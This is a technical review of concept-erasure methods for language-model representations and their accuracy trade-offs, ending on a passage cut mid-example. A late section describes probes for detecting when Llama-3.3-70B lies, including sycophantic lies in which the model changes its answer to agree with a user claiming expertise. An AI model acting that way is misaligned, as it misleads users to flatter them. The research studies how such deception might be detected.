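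The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies from 28 professions, with gender as the concept to erase and BERT representations of 768 numbers. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. When Cascaded LEOPARD kept 150 directions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance, and profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. Hiding gender this well from nonlinear classifiers meant deleting 618 directions, while linear guardedness for a two-valued concept requires deleting only one. With 50 directions kept, gender and profession accuracy both fell to 54.1%. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that transform the representations with neural networks, left profession accuracy at 55.6% and 51.4% and hid gender slightly less well than the 150-direction projection.

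The order was different on DIAL, a set of tweets where the main task is to classify sentiment as happy or sad. The concept is called race, but the labels record whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version balanced for race and sentiment.

| Method | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
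| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 15 directions | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| LEOPARD, standard, 15 directions | 56.8% | 67.4% |

FaRM and KRaM hid race better than LEOPARD and lost less sentiment, so hiding race doesn't require losing as much sentiment as LEOPARD did. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's larger loss to its projection, which has to delete a large subspace when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly. On the biographies, they also found the kind of trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its fairness that Zhao and Gordon had demonstrated in 2022.

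### Obliviator and the cost of each step

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) studies how main-task accuracy falls as erasure proceeds. It replaces projections with a series of small neural networks trained to transform the representations. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of one variable and smooth functions of another. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

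Each network reduces the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original representation. A second step selects functions of the output that preserve this dependence and have no covariance with the concept. These functions become the input to the next network. A supervised variant also uses the main-task labels.

After every round, Akbari and colleagues trained ten nonlinear classifiers to predict the concept and recorded the best accuracy. On Bias in Bios and two DIAL tasks with BERT, the best competing method left this accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, whereas Obliviator brought it close to chance. Using several kinds of classifier mattered because, in one test of a simpler method, neural networks couldn't predict gender better than chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80%. After dimensionality reduction, the neural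 networks did about as well, so the information had already been there in a form that was hard for them to learn from. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence for the independence that the limits assume.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race and sentiment. They used DIAL tweets represented by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. In the 80% condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The columns from 75% to 55% in the table show sentiment accuracy at the stage when race accuracy had fallen to that level. The last column gives the ceiling under full independence, calculated for test data with the same skew and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets:

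| Skew | Before erasure | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 70% |

Hiding race lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, and by almost 15 points with 80% skew. The ceiling applies only when race is fully hidden. At 55%, the stage closest to that, every result is below the ceiling, but this doesn't test the ceiling closely because the classifier started at only about 75% accuracy.

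Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to estimation error, because a skewed sample misrepresents how race and sentiment are related. Their explanation is right if the two are unrelated among tweets in general. If tweets in general have the same skew, the sample is accurate and part of the loss is unavoidable.

### Does the trade-off come from the model?

Akbari and colleagues compared four language models on Bias in Bios. GPT-2's results were similar to BERT's. The newer LLaMA and DeepSeek models kept more information about profession at the same level of gender erasure, and supervised Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss. The researchers conclude that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned and need not reflect a link between gender and profession in the world.

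The limits are consistent with the DeepSeek result. Gender carries at most 1 bit, so H(profession | gender) is at most 1 bit lower than H(profession). With 28 professions, the most common of which accounts for 30% of the biographies, H(profession) could be as high as 4.2 bits. A representation can therefore be independent of gender and still contain a lot of information about profession. The retailer has much less information to lose, because sentiment itself is only 1 bit.

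But the limits depend only on the labels, so a better language model can't raise them. In the archive, no model allows more than 60% accuracy once topic is fully hidden. The conclusion of Akbari and colleagues is plausible for the part of the loss that goes beyond the limit, and even some of that part comes from their method, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows. It compares Obliviator with a new method, a conditional autoencoder, on the same frozen representations:

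| Representation | Gender accuracy, about | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

On BERT, the new method used no profession labels but kept 13 percentage points more than supervised Obliviator. Obliviator's curve had therefore overstated the loss that BERT's representations make unavoidable. The new method's developers made this comparison, and they reported the best of five training runs for each configuration. Gender accuracy also remained above chance, most clearly for LLaMA.

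### What reconstruction preserves

In the conditional autoencoder, an encoder turns the representation x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and the concept. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, z doesn't need to contain it. The engineer can also change the concept in the reconstructed representation by giving the decoder a different label, which is what "steering" in the paper's title refers to.

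The paper proves that no code independent of the concept can keep more information about x than a code with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence. The proof uses the same chain rule as the derivation above, applied to the whole representation instead of sentiment. The proof assumes that x is made up of the concept and other content independent of it, and that x determines both.

Sentiment in the archive is correlated with topic, so it can't be part of that independent content. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can read sentiment from the code alone. For example, the three-value representation is independent of topic, and a decoder given both could reconstruct the sentiment of every review without error, but a classifier that sees only the representation is right just 60% of the time.

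The paper also tests what happens when the assumption fails. In a simulation, the content consists of three random numbers, and a four-valued concept depends on the first of them with a strength α between 0 and 1. Predictions of the concept stayed near chance at every α, and the two unrelated numbers could still be recovered almost perfectly. The related number became gradually harder to predict as α increased, but the paper reports that most of the information about it survived up to α = 0.5.

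That agrees with the correlation limit, which extends to this case. A prediction from the code can explain at most 1 − 0.86α² of the variance in the related number, or 78% at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 1. The paper concludes that small violations do little harm, but this is less reassuring for a yes-or-no property such as sentiment. At ρ = 0.2, a prediction can still explain up to 96% of the variance, but full independence already limits accuracy to 90%.

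In a further experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the concept to erase was toxicity, and the method was meant to preserve the prompt's topic, among other things. Knowing only which of 20 topics a prompt belonged to was enough to predict its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Any representation that still identifies these topics perfectly must therefore reveal toxicity at least that well. After the decoder replaced the model's representations with non-toxic versions, newly trained probes still distinguished toxic prompts from non-toxic ones with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8%. The accuracy of a frozen topic classifier fell from 52.0% to 44.8%.

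## Experiments in which erasure did little harm

In theory, erasing topic can preserve all of the sentiment if the two are unrelated. Several experiments come close to this, though most of them erase gender, dialect, language or the source of a document, and only a few measure sentiment.

### Matching documents across sources and languages

*The Medium Is Not the Message* reports some of the largest benefits of erasure. It concerns collections that combine texts from different sources or languages, such as senators' tweets and summaries of bills. Analysts often compare such texts by the dot product of their embeddings, which can make two texts seem similar just because they come from the same source.

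Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a tax case and −1 for a custody case, and the second is 2 for German and −2 for French. The German summary of the tax case, (1, 2), has a dot product of 1 − 4 = −3 with the French summary of the same case, (1, −2). Its dot product with the German summary of the custody case, (−1, 2), is −1 + 4 = 3, so a search for the most similar text finds the wrong case. Deleting the second number changes the dot products to 1 and −1, and the search finds the right one.

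To test whether LEACE has this effect on real embeddings, the researchers collected documents that describe the same event. They used summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis, Oyez and Wikipedia, 444 pairs of news articles in English and another language, and summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of these three languages, the pool held 1,024 decisions in both languages and 1,760 summaries without a counterpart. The researchers fitted LEACE to the whole pool, then used each paired summary to search for its counterpart. Recall@1 is the share of searches that rank the counterpart first.

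The researchers also grouped newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters of nearby embeddings, and compared the clusters with 21 policy categories such as education. They measured the match by purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The aim was to delete the source of a text from its embedding while keeping its subject.

These are the results for E5-base, a multilingual embedding model:

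| Texts | Deleted concept | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Source | Purity | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| Bills, newspapers and orders | Source | Purity | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | Recall@1 | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | Source | Recall@1 | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| News, English and other | Language | Recall@1 | 0.466 | 0.601 |
| Swiss cases, German and French | Language | Recall@1 | 0.178 | 0.748 |
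| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | Recall@1 | 0.124 | 0.749 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Language | Recall@1 | 0.821 | 0.979 |

Purity and Recall@1 rose for all ten models in each of these comparisons, but by very different amounts. Erasure can uncover shared content only if the model has encoded it. E5-large's score rose from 0.175 to 0.826 on German and Italian cases, while that of the small model MiniLM rose only from 0.003 to 0.023.

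The gains were largest where the concept dominated the embeddings. In the German and French summaries, the direction of greatest variance separated the two languages almost exactly. Across the paired datasets, the share of variance along that direction correlated at 0.79 with the percentage gain in Recall@1.

The Swiss data also suit erasure because a decision's language is almost unrelated to its content. The paired decisions appear in both languages, and the researchers created the unpaired summaries by randomly discarding one of the two versions. The German and French averages therefore differ mainly in language, whereas the retailer's film and kitchen averages differ in sentiment as well as topic. In their formal argument, the researchers likewise assume that content and concept are uncorrelated, and they acknowledge that LEACE may distort the content if they aren't.

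### Tests for side effects

Better matching doesn't rule out damage to other information, so the researchers also looked for losses on unrelated texts. They took one LEACE projection fitted to bills and newspapers and another fitted to LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries. They applied both to embeddings from MiniLM and E5-base-v2 on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests:

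- Five legal search tasks, such as finding relevant court cases or answering questions about consumer contracts.
- Three news search tasks.
- Eight tasks that compare the similarity of sentence embeddings with human ratings.

No score on the search tasks fell by more than 0.009. The largest change was a gain, from 0.197 to 0.218, in a search for earlier court cases. Scores on the sentence similarity tasks hardly changed.

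None of these tasks measures sentiment. Another experiment removed information about language from the representations of translated sentences in 28 datasets, including NollySenti, a set of film reviews. The task was to match each sentence with its translation, and the score rose from 0.807 to 0.839. This doesn't show whether a classifier could still tell praise from criticism.

Broad benchmarks can also miss the loss of a single feature. If variance were spread evenly over 768 directions, deleting one would remove about 0.13% of it. A search engine might work just as well afterwards, even if that direction had held all the sentiment information.

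Still, deleting even one direction can do harm, so the choice of direction matters as well as the number. When the researchers deleted the direction of greatest variance instead of using LEACE, it sometimes helped on the Supreme Court cases and sometimes did worse than no erasure, and it sharply reduced scores on the legal search tasks.

### Where erasing source or language did not help

Erasure did not improve results for pairs of English news articles. The articles came from dozens of publishers, many of which contributed only a few. The researchers suggest grouping similar publishers, for example into local and national newspapers.

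To achieve linear guardedness, LEACE has to make the average embedding of every publisher equal, which is a problem for small groups. If a publisher has only three articles, their average reflects what they happen to be about, so the projection deletes content along with house style. If every publisher had only one article, all the articles would need to have the same embedding.

The evidence on language is also mixed. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, tested LEACE on three multilingual search models. One dataset, LAReQA, has the same questions and answers in 11 languages. The other, CLEF, has English questions and documents in French, German and Italian. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results:

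| Model | Dataset | No erasure | LEACE | LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | LAReQA | 31.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| mContriever | LAReQA | 37.3 | 44.2 | 47.6 |
| LaBSE | LAReQA | 64.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| mDPR | CLEF | 34.6 | 34.6 | 39.1 |
| mContriever | CLEF | 46.1 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| LaBSE | CLEF | 44.2 | 44.6 | 47.0 |

Huang and colleagues propose LANCER, a method that trains the search model both to rank relevant English documents highly and to reduce the average correlation between the numbers in a representation and the language labels. This lets the model reorganize its representations while it learns the search task, unlike a projection applied afterwards. LANCER did better than LEACE in all six comparisons.

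*The Medium Is Not the Message* gives two possible reasons why LEACE did less well here than in the paper's own tests. The models may already perform about as well as they can on standard benchmarks, or erasure may work better for comparing two documents than for comparing a short question with a document.

The results for LaBSE suggest a third factor, which is how much language information the representations contain before erasure. A linear classifier could identify the language of a text from LaBSE's representations with 81.6% accuracy, compared with about 98% for the other two models. LaBSE had been trained on translated sentences and carried less language information, so removing it could help less. On LAReQA, the loss of useful information apparently outweighed that benefit.

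Removing language information can also help when the method is not a linear projection. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then switches off the features associated with particular languages. This improved searches over mixed-language collections, which suggests that language occupies a fairly small and separable part of those embeddings.

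### What the original methods preserved

The papers that introduced the main projection methods also report how much other information survived. Their usual test was to remove gender from a model's representations of short biographies and then use those representations to predict each person's profession.

*Null It Out* ran INLP on three representations of the biographies and refitted the profession classifier. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% with simple word counts, but fell from 78.1% to 73.0% with sums of FastText word vectors and from 80.9% to 75.2% with BERT. Profession remained strikingly easy to predict from BERT, given that this version used 300 gender classifiers and so could delete up to 300 of the 768 directions.

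*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* repeated the test with mean projection, using one direction for each of the 28 professions. Accuracy was 76.7% with word counts, 75.6% with FastText and 75.2% with BERT, compared with 77.1%, 73.6% and 74.7% for INLP. The paper's INLP figure for word counts is lower than the 78.2% that *Null It Out* reports without erasure, so the apparent gain from erasure may not be reliable.

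Far fewer deletions thus gave about the same accuracy as INLP on BERT. Both experiments removed gender differences within individual professions, a stricter goal than equalizing the overall averages for men and women. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEACE, which only equalizes those averages, reduced a nonlinear classifier's profession accuracy on BERT from 80.0% to 79.8%. But another nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 98.6% accuracy, so the removal was very incomplete.

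The same papers tested whether word embeddings still reflected word meanings. SimLex-999 is a list of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between embedding similarity and these ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. *Null It Out* treats this as an improvement in the embeddings, and one might conclude that gender information had made them reflect word meanings less accurately.

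A control experiment in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* points to a different cause:

| Deleted directions | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| One mean projection | 0.385 |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| One mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

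The random directions came from the span of the data, with more weight on directions of high variance. Deleting them produced most of the gain, and most of INLP's improvement came when linear classifiers could already barely detect gender. The paper concludes that the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions. A higher similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a projection has left the meanings of words intact. Although INLP raised similarity scores, it replaced 43 of the 120 closest neighbors of 40 random words, while mean projection replaced 8.

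### The closest tests on topic and sentiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that projects product category out of Amazon reviews and then measures sentiment, although one may well exist. The closest experiments remove dialect from tweets and measure sentiment directly. Two of them use projections.

Saillenfest and Lemberger used LEACE to erase dialect from representations of tweets, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect. LEACE deleted one of 300 dimensions, and sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 75.7%. The model had been trained further on sentiment, so its representations may have encoded sentiment more strongly than general-purpose embeddings would. After the erasure, nonlinear classifiers could still identify the dialect of 84.5% of the tweets, down from 88.0%.

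*Null It Out* varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment. It used 100,000 tweets and the same four levels of skew as Akbari and colleagues, from 50% to 80% of happy tweets in African-American English. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict sentiment, applied INLP to its hidden layer and refitted the final layer. The gap in the table is the difference between dialects in how often the classifier recognized a tweet's true sentiment:

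| Skew | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of this loss is intentional. Accuracy before erasure rises with the skew, presumably because the classifier learns to use dialect as a clue to sentiment. A classifier that ignored dialect might score about 76% at every skew. If so, about 8 of the 17 points lost at 80% skew came from removing dialect, and the other 9 from losing information about sentiment.

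The experiment used the refined version of INLP, which trains each probe on tweets with the same sentiment. In the model x = s·a + t·b + noise, this version deletes only b and leaves sentiment intact even when the labels are correlated, so the model doesn't explain the loss observed in the experiment. One possible explanation is that the network had already merged dialect and sentiment in its hidden layer because it had learned from skewed data.

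*Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) removes topic and measures emotion, so its properties are closer to those in the retailer's problem, but it does not use a projection. Removing topic improved emotion classification on ISEAR, a collection of descriptions of emotional experiences. It made little difference on most of the other collections and did the most harm on SSEC, a collection of tweets, where the classifier had relied so heavily on topic that it couldn't detect enough other evidence of emotion.

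The paper also reports predictions of appraisals, or how people assess the events they describe. Removing topic made these predictions worse throughout, because readers have to infer an appraisal from what happened. The same would apply to a review whose author reports only that the handle came off a frying pan, since the complaint lies entirely in the subject matter.

*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) does the reverse, removing sentiment from 25,000 film reviews to get a cleaner view of their topics. Before removal, several automatically discovered "topics" were really sentiments, such as one whose leading words were "worst", "waste" and "bad". After adversarial training removed the sentiment, the topics contained few sentiment words. If an engineer has no category labels and projects out automatically discovered topics instead, some of those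 topics may be sentiment, and the projection would remove what the engineer wants to keep.

### Conditions that kept the losses small

Weak correlation between the concept and the main task is the explanation with the best experimental support. *Null It Out* changed the skew while keeping the task and the method the same, and the loss grew from one point to 17. Akbari and colleagues found the same pattern with a nonlinear method. For the document embeddings, the researchers didn't vary how strongly source or language was related to content, so the role of weak correlation is inferred from how they built the pairs.

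Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the number of deleted dimensions by changing how many their own projection kept. In the standard version of the method, accuracy fell slowly at first:

| Profession, BERT: dimensions kept | Accuracy | Sentiment, tweets: dimensions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 80.0% | 300 (no erasure) | 75.8% |
| 500 | 78.9% | 150 | 74.9% |
| 300 | 77.9% | 75 | 73.8% |
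| 100 | 73.2% | 50 | 71.6% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 15 | 67.4% |

Deleting half of the dimensions lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. However, the tweets were balanced, so removing dialect did not require removing sentiment. When the labels are correlated, deleting even one dimension can lower sentiment accuracy substantially, as it does in the retailer's archive.

The slow decline also suggests that these representations hold the main-task information in many overlapping forms, so a classifier can use one when another is gone. That would explain why classifiers could still predict profession after 300 rounds of INLP, while about 20 rounds ruined the classifiers Kumar and colleagues had trained on a single yes-or-no question. This is an inference, because the two experiments also differ in their data and in whether the researchers refitted the classifier. A proper test would vary only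 the number of directions that carry the main task.

Some losses may also have gone unnoticed because the researchers didn't measure the property most at risk. The MTEB tests in *The Medium Is Not the Message* didn't cover sentiment or any other property chosen for its correlation with the deleted source, so we don't know whether such a property suffered. The retailer could check this directly by fitting LEACE to reviews with the archive's 90% skew, refitting the sentiment classifier, and comparing its accuracy before and after erasure on good and bad reviews of both films and kitchen goods.

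## Erasure used to study and train language models

An engineer who erases topic can measure sentiment afterwards to see how much sentiment information the projection removed. Results are harder to interpret when researchers erase a property to test whether a language model uses it, because their evidence is the drop in accuracy. If the deleted directions also encoded a second property, the drop may have come from losing that property instead.

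### Amnesic probing

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues took BERT's vectors for the words of a sentence, used INLP to delete a grammatical property from them, and passed the results to the layer that predicts a word from each vector.

Almost any change to a network's vectors does some harm, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The random control deletes as many directions as the erasure did, but chooses them at random. The selectivity control restores the erased property by attaching 32 extra numbers to each vector as a code for its label, then retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

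The results below are for sentences with no hidden words. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and the model predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any deletion.

| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, property deleted | Accuracy, property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
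| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical role, part of speech and names are important for word prediction. The evidence is good for the 12 parts of speech, where deleting the property lowered accuracy by 32 points and random deletion lowered it by about 4. The evidence is weak for grammatical role, because INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions and lowered accuracy by 87 points, while deleting that many at random lowered it by 82. Giving grammatical role back to the model restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the projection had removed other information too.

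In a second version, BERT had to predict hidden words from their context. INLP ran for so many rounds to remove grammatical role that it erased the vectors entirely, and accuracy was 4.67% in both the experiment and the random control.

A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's predictions. The prediction layer therefore relied on neither the property nor anything else in the deleted directions. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the layer might have relied on something else in those directions.

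### Why a drop is ambiguous

The random control shows whether the choice of directions matters, but not which property in them the model used. The retailer's archive illustrates the problem. The frozen classifier a·x measures sentiment and ignores topic. Suppose a researcher tests whether it uses topic, with representations of 768 numbers:

| Step | Accuracy on the archive |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 97.7% |
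| Delete one random direction | 97.7% |
| Delete the topic direction by mean projection | 66.0% |
| Give each review's topic back and refit | 97.0% |

The projection leaves s − 0.8t, which mixes the sentiment and topic values. Once the classifier receives the topic as an extra input, it can separate them again, and it can also use the fact that most film reviews in the archive are positive. Both controls support a false conclusion, because the large drop suggests that the classifier uses topic and the recovery suggests that the projection removed nothing else.

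A researcher could avoid this mistake by balancing the four kinds of review before estimating the directions, or detect it by first trying the method on a clean classifier, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. Balancing is much harder for grammar. The word "the" is always a determiner, so no sample can contain it equally often as a determiner and as a verb. A representation that completely hid part of speech could not distinguish "the" from "rotate".

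This overlap may explain why accuracy fell more for some words than for others. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had previously predicted "and", "of" and "a". Elazar and colleagues infer that part of speech matters more for small, closed classes of words. But a few very common words make up most determiners, so the direction for "determiner" may largely be the direction for those words.

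Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. They treat the deleted information as an approximation to the property and advise caution about causal conclusions.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

The choice of method can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. *LEACE* repeated the experiment on part of speech, erasing it from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE, which deleted far fewer directions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

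Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, although they used INLP. They subtracted the random control from the result at each layer, which may explain why their result differs from the INLP peak at layer 6. If so, the layer 6 peak reflects the number of deleted directions more than the role of part of speech.

Information erased at one layer may reappear in later ones. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had recovered much of the information, presumably from features that the linear deletion had missed.

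Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced in 2023, erases a property at every layer. The procedure computes the LEACE projection at the first layer and applies it. It then runs the altered vectors through the next layer and computes a new projection from the output. Fitting all the projections to the unaltered model would not work reliably, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive.

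The experiment measured how many bits a language model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The last column gives the figure for a predictor that knows only how common each word piece is and ignores the context:

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
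| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletions of the same size had little effect, so the models depended on something in the deleted directions. It is less clear how much they depended on part of speech, because SAL did far more harm than LEACE. This can happen with frozen models because the two projections have different ranges. The paper concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

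LEACE probably overestimated it as well. After scrubbing, two of the Pythia models in the table did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Missing information about part of speech can't explain this, since that predictor doesn't get any from context either. The scrubbed models must also have made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because their layers received vectors unlike those in training.

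### Negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT

Billa (2026) used a stricter random control in an appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a paper mainly about which layers change during fine-tuning. Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (one sentence following from another) from each of BERT's 12 layers.

Each deletion removed one direction. A direction that separates two classes often carries more of the vectors' variance than a random direction, so deleting it could do more harm for that reason alone. Billa therefore matched the random deletions to the real ones in energy, which is roughly how much a deletion removes from the vectors.

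The measure was the fraction by which erasure shrank the distance between the two inputs in a minimal pair, which differ only in the concept. A value of 0.1 means that the distance shrank by 10%.

| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Entailment | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

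The random deletions gave values between −0.007 and 0.001, so the deleted directions carried information about the concepts, mostly more in the later layers. But about 90% or more of the distance remained in every case, so a single direction captured only a small part of what changes when a sentence becomes negative. This fits the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that one sentiment direction describes individual pairs of texts rather poorly.

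Billa also ran a set of tasks to check that each erasure was specific to its concept. The erasures passed eight of 11 checks and failed these three:

- **Scope of negation.** BERT had to fill in words such as "not" and "never" in template sentences. It scored 96.3% before erasure, and deleting negation did not produce the expected drop. Billa writes that the high score left no room to detect one. A high score leaves plenty of room for a drop, however. The paper's other remark, that the task was too easy, is more convincing: BERT could probably solve it without the deleted direction.
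- **Negation and entailment.** Deleting negation should have made this task harder. At layer 6 it did, with accuracy falling from 59% to 45.7%. Averaged over the deep layers, the effect went slightly the wrong way, because at some layers the deletion helped. Billa's explanation is that it removed misleading similarities between sentence vectors.
- **Side effects of erasing entailment.** Billa required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, apparently between the vectors before and after erasure. The paper reports a failure at three layers, but of the values it lists (0.941, 0.953 and 0.964), only the first is too low. Removing one direction may matter more here because the vectors represent pairs of sentences, which contain less redundant information.

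The failure on negation and entailment is the most relevant to amnesic probing. The deleted direction contained negation, but it also affected how similar sentences looked in general, and this effect was strong enough to hide the first. Testing on several tasks can reveal such a problem, but comparing with random deletions of matched energy can't, because a random direction is unlikely to carry any particular second property. Billa presents the erasure analysis only as supporting evidence, which seems right given these failures.

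### Truth directions across domains

Researchers also train linear probes to detect when a language model produces a falsehood. A probe trained on statements about geography may learn something that separates true from false statements only in geography. This is similar to the retailer's problem, with truth in place of sentiment and the kind of statement in place of topic.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied truthfulness mainly in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also built two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the expectation-inverted set, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the request and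 counts as a lie.

The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random honest example above a random dishonest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | Same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| The five types of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
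| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types of truth | About 0.28 |

The value of 0.28 means that the probe usually ranked false statements above true ones. The ranking reversed because a factually true statement is honest in one setting and dishonest in the other, just as "unpredictable" is praise for a film but criticism of a car.

A single probe trained on all the domains nevertheless did about as well as the best individual probes. No linear probe could have done this if the model had represented only factual truth and the user's request, in separate directions, because a probe that ranks true statements higher in the first setting would also do so in the second. The model must therefore also encode some combination of the two. Poor transfer between two domains shows only that training on one of them failed to find a shared direction, which may still exist.

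The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to transfer. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred well. Ying and colleagues obtained much better predictions from

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This quantity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not very surprising. Two probes can have weights that look unrelated and still rank the same examples in nearly the same order, because representations hardly vary in most of their directions.

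### Separating shared from specific directions

Ying and colleagues ran INLP in stages to separate general truth directions from specific ones. They first trained a probe on all domains together, deleted its direction, and repeated this several times. They then deleted directions that worked for groups of similar domains, and finally trained probes on each domain alone.

The first truth direction found using all domains had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading examples, and the next four also did well in every domain. After these directions and those found for groups of domains were deleted, most of the remaining directions were accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. The representations therefore contain both general and domain-specific truth directions. The number of directions is less informative, because INLP can find many directions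 for a concept that one well-chosen deletion would hide.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth in one domain and retrained all the probes. AUROC in the erased domain fell to about 0.5, while probes for the other domains remained as accurate as before on their own data. When tested on each other's data, these probes still worked well for some pairs of domains but failed for others. They infer that many truth directions belong to only some domains.

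A small example shows why this inference needs care. Suppose that true and false statements differ by these vectors, where the first number is general truth and the others are specific to one domain:

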